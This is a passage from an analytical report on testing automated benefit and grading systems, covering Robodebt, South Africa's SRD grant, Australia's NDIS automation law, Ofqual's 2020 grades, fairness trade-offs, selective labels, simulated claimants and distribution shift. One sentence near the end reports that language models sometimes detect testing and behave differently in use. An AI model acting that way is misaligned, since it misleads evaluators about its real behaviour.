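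The limit on spending was not an eligibility rule. A tester given only the income limit and the definition of income could therefore confirm that the software applied both without learning that the system was also holding down the number of recipients. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on 'exclusionary' SRD grant* (2026) reports that the 2024/25 budget covered about eight million people, although the government acknowledged that up to 18.3 million might qualify.

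The government appealed and told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether the online system excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The High Court's findings could therefore still be overturned.

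The case also shows why a single error figure should be read with caution. According to allAfrica, the two organisations told the appeal court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that SASSA rejected 99% of appeals. These are one side's figures, and even if they are right, better databases would not fix an unlawful definition of income or help people who can't apply online.

### Rules that depend on judgement

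Many legal rules have no exact boundary that a programmer could code. Legal philosophers call such rules open-textured because some cases are clear and others need judgement. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but less clearly covers a child's electric scooter. Benefit laws contain similar terms, such as "reasonable rent" and "genuine need".

Suppose the law allows the invented housing-benefit system to cover only "reasonable" rent. To make this testable, the agency declares rent reasonable if it is at most 110% of the local median for a home of that size. A solver can prove that the software applies this limit, and a tester can check homes at 109%, 110% and 111%. But the limit would exclude a wheelchair user whose adapted flat costs 125% of the median, even if no cheaper flat met their needs. It would also accept an applicant who pays 105% of the median for a barely habitable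 room.

If the agency adds an exception for wheelchair users, it may still leave out someone who needs to live near a hospital, or who can't move because a violent former partner is looking for them. The word "reasonable" lets an official consider such circumstances even if the designers of a fixed test didn't think to include them.

Suppose the 110% limit gives a different answer from a careful legal assessment in one case out of 200. In 1,000,000 decisions a year, that would be 5,000 errors, and tests against the limit would find none of them.

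With a fixed test, claimants can predict the result, and two people with the same rent and home get the same answer. Officials who use judgement may be inconsistent or prejudiced, and outsiders may struggle to prove it. Parliament can therefore have good reasons to replace a vague word with a number. It is a problem when an agency does this while the statute still requires it to consider each person's circumstances.

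An agency can keep some of that judgement by using a fixed test only to approve claims. The housing-benefit system could accept any rent up to 110% of the median and send higher rents to an official. The wheelchair user would then get a proper assessment instead of an automatic refusal. The system would make some wrongful awards, and officials would have more work, but nobody would lose a benefit just because their circumstances were missing from the list.

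### Australia's law on computer judgements

Australia has passed a law that lets computers apply fixed tests to some questions of judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as in force, although some changes to the scheme start later.

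The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's July *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines an "evaluative determination" as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if its chief executive is satisfied that the claim meets the legal conditions. Being satisfied is a state of mind, even if the condition is as simple as a deadline.

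Before a computer can make such a determination, the chief executive must issue a written set of rules, called a standard operating procedure instrument. It lists circumstances that a computer can identify objectively and the outcome that must always follow from them. If a case fits none of these circumstances, a person decides. In the memorandum's example, a computer could approve a claim for assistive technology if the item is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

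This arrangement makes verification easier because the instrument fixes the outcomes. But someone still has to establish that the listed circumstances justify the same outcome every time, including for people whose situations the chief executive didn't anticipate.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) that, to their knowledge, the bill's explicit automation of discretion was unprecedented in Australian law. They argued that computers generally shouldn't exercise discretion unless this clearly benefits the person affected, and noted that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting claims. The assistive-technology example in the revised memorandum partly meets this objection, but the law does not limit automated judgements to approvals.

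The law initially covers four sections of the NDIS Act, mainly on claims and payments, where the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament can reject. If a section involves judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate.

As a safeguard, the chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that automated actions are ones a person could validly take, which may include testing and legal checks. Failing to take these steps doesn't in itself invalidate a decision. The agency must also publish a proposed instrument seven days before the chief executive makes it. The chief executive can replace a wrong decision but cannot delegate this power, which Brennan and colleagues expect to cause delays. Existing rights to independent review continue.

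The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no Senate changes to automation. The chief executive can therefore write the detailed rules, arrange for software to apply them and take responsibility for checking the software.

### Why fairness constraints conflict

Some constraints sound fair separately but can't all be met at once. Suppose the housing-benefit agency uses a risk score to choose households for investigation. It might want three things to be equal across groups: the share of flagged households that really have an overpayment (precision), the share of overpayments the system misses (the miss rate), and the false positive rate.

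These figures depend on each other and on the base rate, the share of households in the group with an overpayment. Call the base rate p, precision PPV, the miss rate FNR and the false positive rate FPR. In a group of N households, pN have an overpayment, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N households without an overpayment gives:

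FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 households. In group A, 20% have an overpayment, and in group B, 10% do. The system has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups.

In group A, it finds 1,200 of the 2,000 overpayments and wrongly flags 1,200 of the 8,000 households with no overpayment, a false positive rate of 15%. In group B, it finds 600 of the 1,000 overpayments and wrongly flags 600 of the 9,000 households with no overpayment, a rate of 6.7%. The gap is more than eight percentage points, but the agency's third constraint allows only two.

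The agency could make the false positive rates equal, but one of the other figures would then differ:

| What the agency makes equal | Precision, A and B | Miss rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 50% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 15% and 6.7% |
| Miss rate and false positive rate | 50% and 31% | 40% and 40% | 15% and 15% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 50% and 50% | 73% and 40% | 6.7% and 6.7% |

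In the second row, the agency wrongly flags 750 more households in group B without helping anyone in group A. In the third row, it wrongly flags 667 fewer households in group A but misses 667 more overpayments there. If the agency instead kept precision at 50% and the miss rates equal, it would have to miss about 86% of overpayments in both groups to meet the two-point limit.

Better software can reduce all these errors, but the conflict remains as long as the base rates differ and the system flags some households correctly and others wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity in 2017 in work on scores that American courts used to predict reoffending.

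The identity does not determine which inequality is acceptable. Equal precision means a flag is equally likely to be right in either group, while equal false positive rates mean households without an overpayment face the same risk of investigation in either group. A government also has to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate, and whether it may lawfully set different score thresholds for different groups. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for its welfare model.

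It can also change what happens after a flag. A wrong flag does much less harm if it leads to a short letter than if it leads to a home visit and suspended payments. Policy may also affect the base rate. If group A has more overpayments because its members have irregular earnings and must report every change, simpler reporting rules could reduce both the overpayments and the conflict between the fairness measures.

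### Who should declare the constraints?

The agency that runs the system is well placed to write a first draft of the constraints because it knows its caseload, its data and what each rule means in practice, and can correct a faulty constraint quickly. But it may be under pressure to save money. The inquiry into Robodebt described officials going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, according to the preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An agency under such pressure could choose a constraint because it reduces spending and then truthfully report that the software meets it.

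A legislature has the strongest claim to decide questions of principle, such as whether a computer may refuse a claim on a ground that requires judgement. Brennan and colleagues argue that Parliament should specify which decisions the NDIS can automate, because these decisions affect fundamental rights. But legislators can't anticipate every detail, and statutes are slow to change. Changing a statute also doesn't update the software that applies it. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled income support through an automated system. The Ombudsman reported that the system had not been updated when the law changed.

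A regulator could apply consistent standards across agencies and gain experience that no single department has. It could require a tolerated failure rate or check that each constraint matches its legal source. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended considering a body empowered to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. A regulator has a weaker claim to decide how much a state should spend on benefits or which group should bear more errors, because voters cannot remove it over those choices.

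People affected by a system often know about cases that officials overlook. A grant applicant knows that a deposit may be a gift, and a casual worker knows that annual income is a poor guide to earnings in a particular fortnight. The inquiry recommended consulting advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and consulting frontline staff while designing new programmes. Consultation has limits, since organised groups may not represent everyone and taxpayers also have an interest in the outcome. The NDIS law's seven-day publication rule gives people time to read an instrument, but little time to find someone it would harm and persuade the agency to change it.

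In the most defensible arrangement, the legislature would decide which judgements a computer may make and which errors are intolerable. The agency would draft the detailed constraints, affected people and frontline staff would supply difficult cases, and an independent reviewer would check the result against the law. Courts would still have to decide whether the law itself was valid, as in South Africa.

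### Does writing constraints down expose errors early?

Supporters of formal testing reasonably reply that writing constraints down makes mistakes in them easier to find. An instruction to "recover overpayments" can hide many assumptions, but anyone who turns it into a formula has to choose among them. For example, researchers found a conflict in French housing-benefit law when they coded it.

Robodebt partly supports this reply. The averaging rule was simple enough for government lawyers to identify the legal problem from a description of the proposal, before the software existed. If the agency had published the formula alongside the statutory rule, a worked example like the one above would have exposed the difference. Whiteford argues that the outcomes were foreseeable when the scheme began, but his warning about averaging came in 2017, when the agency was already raising debts.

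The case also shows the limit of the reply, because finding the error didn't stop the launch. Officials went ahead despite the legal doubts, and the inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A written constraint gives critics something to examine, but they also need access to it and enough authority to delay the system.

The inquiry recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees with the advice. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A certificate for an automated decision system could require the same evidence, along with a statement signed by an independent lawyer that links each constraint to a provision of the law. For Robodebt, that lawyer would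 have had to explain how a rule about fortnightly income allowed an agency to use an annual average.

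## How well do past, synthetic and simulated cases stand in for real ones?

An agency can test its system by replaying past cases, generating artificial records or having language models play claimants. Past cases are real, but the agency knows the right answer for only some of them. Artificial records tend to leave out people in unusual circumstances, and simulated claimants are usually easier to deal with than real ones. All three methods can reveal faults, but each can give a misleading failure rate.

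### Past cases with missing answers

Suppose the housing-benefit agency wants to test a new risk score on the old files of 10,000 households. Officials found 1,000 of these households suspicious and investigated them for that reason. The table includes facts about the other 9,000 that the agency doesn't know.

| | Households | With an overpayment | Flagged by the score | Flagged and with an overpayment |
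|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| Not investigated | 9,000 | 900 (unknown) | 900 | 180 (unknown) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 480 |

Using only the first row, the agency would conclude that 60% of the flags are correct and that the score finds 75% of overpayments. The true figures for all households are 34% and 37%. The false positive rate, however, makes the score look worse than it is, because it is 33% among investigated households but 11% overall. The agency may know that its sample is biased without knowing which way to correct each figure.

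In the selective-labels problem, an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, policing and financial auditing in which a decision determines whether the outcome is known. On a child-maltreatment hotline, for instance, the agency learns the outcome only if staff decide to follow up the call. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers studying lending found tests on approved applicants misrepresented a model's accuracy and fairness for applicants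 as a whole.

Replaying eligibility decisions has the same weakness. An old refusal shows that an official refused the claim, but not that the applicant was ineligible. If the new system also refuses it, that counts as agreement, even if both are wrong. Lawyers can work out the right answer from the file, but the file contains only what officials asked for. If a language-model agent would have requested a different document, nobody knows what the applicant would have sent.

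An agency that retrains a model on its own selective records can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. The data contain no rejected applicants, so nothing in them can show that the model is wrong. Retraining then moves the model to the most extreme setting allowed, however far that is from the right one.

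### Ways to fill the gaps

The most direct remedy is to investigate some households at random, as Cnaf does every year. If the agency checked a random 500 of the 9,000 uninvestigated households, it would find overpayments in about 50 and could estimate that between 660 and 1,140 of the 9,000 had one. But the score would flag only about 50 of the 500, too few to measure its precision well. If 10 of those flagged households had an overpayment, the true share among flagged households could be from about 10% to 34%.

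Random investigation depends on investigators being able to find the truth. It also burdens people nobody suspects, although an agency can reinvestigate cases without consequences for claimants, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model.

Another remedy uses differences in strictness between officials. Suppose the agency assigns applications to officials at random. One official approves 90 out of 100, and later checks show that 18 of those 90 applicants were ineligible. A stricter colleague also receives 100 and approves 70, of whom 10 were ineligible. To compare the software with the stricter official, a tester takes the 90 files the first official approved and has the software reject the 20 it rates riskiest. If 12 of those 20 were ineligible, the software has approved six ineligible people out of 70, compared with the stricter official's 10.

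The comparison also shows that eight of the 20 people the software rejected were wrongly refused. It provides no outcomes for the 10 applicants whom even the lenient official refused, so it can't give the full rate of wrongful refusals. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same limit in medicine, where such methods don't supply the true outcome for patients whose outcome nobody ever observes. The method also fails if the lenient official gets easier cases.

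The agency can instead use a second model to predict the missing outcomes from the known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes this approach. It notes that nobody can work out a model's accuracy for the whole population, or some of its group disparities, without further assumptions. The main assumption is that the files contain everything relevant that led officials to investigate. If officials acted on tip-offs they didn't record, the predictions will probably be wrong.

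Even complete files may not be enough. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. Those corrections give more weight to the kinds of people the sample under-represents, but if officials never investigate pensioners, the sample contains none to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This assumes the experts are right when they agree, which isn't true if they share a prejudice or misread the law in the same way.

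### England's exam grades in 2020

Each household in the table either had an overpayment or didn't, even if nobody checked, but the exam results that a government model had to predict in England in 2020 never existed. In March the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which most take at 18 and which decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding socially distanced exams, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. Ofqual instead had to find a way to calculate grades for about 718,000 A-level and 4.8 million GCSE entries.

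Ofqual describes its method in an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their estimates would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual relied mainly on the rankings, both because of this increase and because research suggested that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades.

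In April and May 2020 Ofqual and the exam boards tested 11 models. Three started from a school's past grades, five predicted pupils' marks from their earlier exam results, and three predicted the probability of each grade. All were designed to produce a set of grades for each school and subject, to be given out to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Ofqual chose one of the three models that used past grades. Suppose 20% of a school's biology pupils had earned at least an A in recent years. Given each group's earlier exam results, national patterns would have predicted 25% for those pupils and 30% for this year's. The model would add the difference of five percentage points to the school's record, giving 25%. In a class of 20, the five pupils their teachers ranked highest would get at least an A. A final adjustment kept national results close to those of earlier years.

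### What the replay measured

Ofqual tested the models by using them to predict the 2019 grades, which it already knew. It used only results from before 2019 as historical data, because including the 2019 results could have made the models look too accurate. The table shows how often four of the models predicted the exact A-level grade.

| Model | Biology | French | Drama | Religious studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
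| Chosen model | 65.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Same model, with less weight on the past results of small groups | 66.4% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 58.4% |
| One of the best models based on marks | 65.6% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
| Weakest model | 38.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

The modified version in the second row was slightly more accurate than the chosen model in these subjects and in all four GCSE subjects compared. Ofqual preferred the chosen model partly because its errors depended less on a school's social and ethnic mix.

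Ofqual then tested the chosen model on 55 A-level subjects. The share of exact matches ranged from 27% in Italian to 68% in history. The average, weighted by the number of candidates, was about 61%, so the model gave the wrong grade for roughly 287,000 of 733,000 entries.

Ofqual's summary emphasised that in 51 of the 55 subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade. This figure leaves out schools with fewer than 10 candidates in the subject. With those schools included, only 41 subjects pass 90%. Ofqual had a reason to exclude them, because it planned to give more weight to teachers' estimates for small groups. But the test didn't include that extra weighting, so it didn't cover the full procedure Ofqual went on to use. An error of one grade can also be enough for a student to miss a university place.

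### The missing rankings

Ofqual's model needed teachers' rankings of pupils, but teachers hadn't produced any for 2019, so Ofqual tested it using the actual order of exam marks instead. This gave the model part of the answer it was supposed to predict. Ofqual's interim report names tied marks as the only limitation of this substitution, although it later says that the accuracy figures assume correct rankings.

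Suppose a class has six pupils, and the exam gives the top two an A, the next two a B and the last two a C. A model that predicts two of each grade and assigns them in exam order gets all six right. If the teacher instead ranks the second-placed pupil fourth, that pupil gets a B instead of an A, and the third-placed pupil gets an A instead of a B. The model still predicts the right number of each grade for the class, but two of the six pupils have the wrong grade.

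The replay could measure how well the model predicted each school's results, but not how many errors the teachers' rankings would add. In the research that Ofqual cites, the correlation between teachers' estimates and exam grades ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ofqual mentions some evidence that teachers had become less accurate at ranking A-level pupils since a recent reform. Repeating the test with rankings scrambled to a similar degree would have given a more realistic accuracy figure.

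The bias checks before the launch had a similar gap. They compared schools with different mixes of pupils, so they could not show whether teachers ranked some pupils too low within a school.

### Why did the grades collapse?

When the A-level results came out in August 2020, nearly 40% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and within days the government let them use the teacher's grade if it was higher, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’: Government pushed forward with flawed A-level algorithm despite other options*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned their calculated grades. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned.

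Nobody can measure how accurate the 2020 grades were, because no exams took place. The replay suggests that about four in ten A-level grades would have been wrong even with perfect rankings, so inaccuracy was a serious problem for individuals. But the grades that replaced them were probably no more accurate. In the studies Ofqual cites, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. The new errors mostly favoured students, who had little reason to protest.

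Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that a "better" algorithm wouldn't have been significantly more acceptable. This explanation suited Ofqual because it took blame away from its choice of model, but the experience of the other three UK nations supports it. The four nations' models differed, yet none won public confidence. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of all four cases, concluded that a key cause was the perception that poorer students had lost out, although official analyses showed that attainment gaps had not widened.

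People's objections to the method therefore seem to have mattered more than inaccuracy. A student's grade depended on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, and nothing the student did after March could change it. A more accurate model with the same inputs would have had the same problem.

A replay could not have measured this objection, but other tests might have. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that people had reviewed few individual results before release, and that tests of public acceptability had focused on the process rather than its effects on individuals. Ofqual could have shown students and teachers example results, including one for a strong pupil at a school with weak past grades, and asked whether these were acceptable.

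### Synthetic records

Benefit files contain addresses, medical details and details of family disputes, so an agency may not want to give them to a supplier. It can provide synthetic records instead. A programmer can write rules that generate invented people, or fit a statistical model to real records and use it to generate new ones. The model might reproduce, for example, the share of claimants who rent privately and the way rent rises with household size.

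Synthetic records can lose patterns that the model generating them doesn't measure. Suppose that of 100,000 real claimants, 2,000 were recently bereaved, 1,000 received a lump sum, and 500 were in both groups, because life insurance often pays out after a death. A generator that reproduces each share separately would give a lump sum to 1% of bereaved people, or 20. The total for each group would be right, but only 20 people would be in both groups instead of 500. An agency testing whether its system wrongly counts one-off payments as income would need those missing people most.

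A generator that measures pairs of characteristics would restore this group but could still lose combinations of three or more. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million possible combinations. Most can't appear even once in 100,000 files, so the generator has no examples of them to learn from. Protecting privacy removes still more, because unusual people are the easiest to recognise. Some generators protect them by adding random noise to the number of people in each group. Noise that is typically around 10 hardly changes a group of 4,000 but can erase a group of four.

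An agency can add rare cases to a test to help find faults. If care-home residents make up 30% of the test cases but only 2% of real applicants, the agency must reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

Invented cases also need correct answers to test a system against. Lawyers or a separate program can work out the right award for an invented household. But if the program that generates the households also sets which ones were overpaid, testing a risk score on them only measures how well the score agrees with that program.

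### Language models that play claimants

Fixed records can't show how well an agent holds a conversation, so developers give a second language model a role and a goal and let it talk to the agent. In the housing-benefit test, the instructions might describe a tenant who has lost a job, pays $900 in rent and wants to know why a payment stopped. The tester then checks whether the agent asked for the right documents and recorded the right facts.

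The best evidence on such simulations comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or online shop. They had 451 people play the customers, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. If a benefits agency faced a gap as large as the widest of these, its simulation would undercount failures by about 14,000 in every 100,000 conversations.

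The simulated customers made the agent's work easier because they tended to provide all the details at once and stay polite, while real people often gave incomplete information and lost patience. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the models playing customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs.

Zhou and colleagues also combined measures of behaviour, task results and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored no better. In a small trial, instructions based on the study's findings made some behaviour more human but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

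The automatic marking, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, was another weak point. People considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those marked as passes. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark. Neither measure would be enough in a benefits test, because a claimant can be satisfied with an award that is legally wrong.

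### Differences between groups

A simulator can also represent some groups better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks. The last column of the table shows the gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated users, averaged across six levels of difficulty.

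| Participants | Agent's success with people | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English speakers, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| African American Vernacular English speakers, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
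| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

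The overall success rates were close, but the results differed more when broken down by task difficulty. The researchers chose a set of tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time overall with simulated users, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On some moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each one only five times, and an agent that fails a task five times might succeed on the sixth. This can't explain the gap between the American groups, whose tasks came from the same pool.

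In both studies, volunteers played customers, so the exact figures may not apply to people whose rent depends on the answer. But an agency can copy the design by running thousands of simulated conversations to find faults, then repeating some of the tasks with real claimants from each group it serves. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar combination, in which people complete a sample of both easy and hard tasks.

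### Simulating a whole population

Researchers also use language models to simulate entire populations. They can give each simulated person an age, income and family, then ask how the group would react to a new policy.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that governments should not base important decisions on such simulations unless they meet three preconditions:

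- Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Developers should check them against what members of those groups report, not only against official records, and disclose which differences between people the model can't capture.
- Do not simulate people without their participation. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and have a formal chance to contest its results.
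- Do not simulate without accountability. The record should name who made each important choice, the body that ordered the simulation should not control its validation, and people it affects should have a way to challenge it.

Luo and colleagues wrote these preconditions for forecasts, which are especially hard to validate. Suppose a government asks how many people would stop claiming housing benefit if applications moved online. If it makes the change, it can't observe how many would have stopped without it. Luo and colleagues say that methods for dealing with selective labels don't solve this. Forecasts can also help a government do harm, because the same model of immigrants' behaviour could be used to improve services for them or to plan deportations.

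A test of a system is usually easier to validate, because the agency can repeat it with real people. How far the first precondition applies depends on the test. An agency that checks whether coded rules calculate an invented family's award correctly makes no claim about how such families behave. But the precondition applies in full if a language model plays a disabled claimant and the agency concludes that its system serves disabled people well. The results for African American Vernacular English speakers show why.

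The second precondition matters most for forecasts, where choosing which outcomes to measure is partly a political decision. Claimants should help choose the main scenarios and review the failures, since they know of circumstances that officials overlook. But requiring public participation in every routine software test would slow urgent repairs.

The third applies to testing almost unchanged. Someone outside the agency that wants to launch the software should validate the simulated claimants. The agency should also publish who wrote the scenarios, which groups they left out and how the results compared with tests on real people. Claimants refused by the system could then check whether it had been tested on cases like theirs.

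## What remains of a test result when live cases differ from test cases?

A test result describes the cases the agency tested. If live cases differ from them, the agency can still put an upper limit on the live failure rate, but the limit rises with the size of the difference, which nobody knows before launch. If one live case in 50 is of a kind that nobody tested, a tested limit of 0.1% becomes about 2.1%. The launch itself can change the cases, because applicants and officials respond to the system. The software also usually changes after the test.

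### Four ways in which live cases differ

A difference between test cases and live cases is called distribution shift. The first three kinds below are standard in machine learning, and benefits agencies also have to deal with new laws.

- Covariate shift means that different people apply. The agency tests the housing-benefit system on claims from the capital, then launches it in farming districts, where more applicants have seasonal incomes.
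- Label shift means that the share of cases with a particular true answer changes. If employers start reporting wages directly to the agency, fewer claims will contain errors.
- Concept shift means that the link between recorded circumstances and the right answer changes. Two adults at one address used to be a couple in most cases, so the agency counted their incomes together. As rents rise, more unrelated adults share flats, and the same record more often belongs to someone who qualifies alone.
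- New law changes the right answer directly. If parliament raises the income limit from $2,000 to $2,200 a month, an applicant with $2,100 becomes eligible overnight, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

New law is the easiest of these to handle, because the agency can read the text, work out the new answers and retest before the law takes effect. The others come without notice and rarely one at a time. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, write that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

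### The same model with fewer errors to find

Label shift alone can ruin a good test result. Suppose a risk model flags 80% of claims that contain errors and clears 80% of correct claims. Its developers test it on 1,000 claims, half of which contain errors, to have plenty of both kinds to study. The model flags 400 of the 500 claims with errors and 100 of the 500 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80%.

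In live use, only 5% of claims contain errors. Out of 1,000 claims, the model now flags 40 of the 50 with errors and 190 of the 950 correct ones, so its precision is 40 out of 230, or about 17%. If p is the share of claims with errors, the general formula for this model is:

precision = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

| Claims with errors | Right flags per 1,000 claims | Wrong flags per 1,000 claims | Precision |
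|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 18% (as in Cnaf's random sample) | 144 | 164 | 47% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The model and its overall accuracy of 80% are the same in every row. An agency that watched only accuracy would not notice that its inspectors were spending most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

The agency can correct for this if it knows the live share of errors, for instance from random checks. But this correction assumes that the model still catches 80% of errors. If automatic wage reports remove the easy errors, the ones that remain will be harder to spot. If the model catches only half of them, its precision at a 5% error share falls to about 12%.

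### A limit that holds for any shift

One inequality covers every kind of shift. Take the set of all cases that the system gets wrong. The test failure rate is this set's share of the test cases, and the live failure rate is its share of the live cases. The total variation distance is the largest possible gap between the test share and the live share of any set of cases. The gap for the system's mistakes can't be larger than that, so:

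live failure rate ≤ test failure rate + total variation distance

When there are only a few types of case, the distance is easy to calculate by adding up the increases in their shares. Suppose pensioners make up 30% of test cases and 35% of live ones, students go from 10% to 12%, and everyone else falls from 60% to 53%. If nothing changes within these groups, the distance is 5 + 2 = 7 percentage points.

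Suppose the housing-benefit system has passed 3,000 tests without a mistake, which puts an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. After the launch, 2% of live cases are of kinds that nobody tested, while the rest resemble the test cases. The distance is 2%, so the limit rises to about 2.1%, or up to 21,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,000. Even a million clean tests of the same kinds would leave the limit at 2%, because only tests of the missing kinds can lower it further.

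This worst case assumes that the system gets every untested case wrong. If it gets one in ten of them wrong, the live failure rate is at most about 0.3%. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) shows that the loss of accuracy depends only on how far a shift moves cases towards the kinds the model gets wrong. A large shift can therefore be harmless or even helpful. On one of the paper's 14 datasets, about people's incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points.

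The inequality holds only under two conditions. First, a "case" must include its legally correct answer, so a new law adds to the distance even if the same people apply. Second, the system must treat a case the same way in a test as in use. Recent language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, as OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports, so they may behave differently in use.

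A proof is much less vulnerable than a test result to differences between live cases and test cases. It covers every combination of facts, so it holds even when the mix of applicants changes, though a new law or wrong input data can undermine it.

### Why nobody can measure the distance before launch

Before launch, the agency has no live cases to compare with the test cases. It can measure how much its caseload changed in earlier years, but the next change may have a different cause, such as a factory closure or a pandemic. According to *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), the fundamental problem with shifts over time is the difficulty of characterising data that keep changing.

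Even a batch of live files would give a poor estimate of the distance between test and live cases. Two random samples of 10,000 households from the same year would have hardly any records in common, because incomes, rents and addresses vary, so a direct comparison would put the distance near 100% even though nothing had shifted. Grouping households into broad types solves this problem but hides any change within a type. Nguyen and colleagues' result also means that data on applicants alone can't reliably separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, which limits monitoring for drift after launch.

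The agency can at least simulate the passage of time by building the model on files up to one date and testing it on later ones. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, explains when this matters. A random selection of past transactions is a suitable test if an analyst wants to find fraud among them, but stopping new fraud requires a test on later transactions, because a random selection would make the model look too good. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) trained and tested its models on a single cohort, with outcomes measured at the same time, and likewise warns that a social service would probably see lower accuracy.

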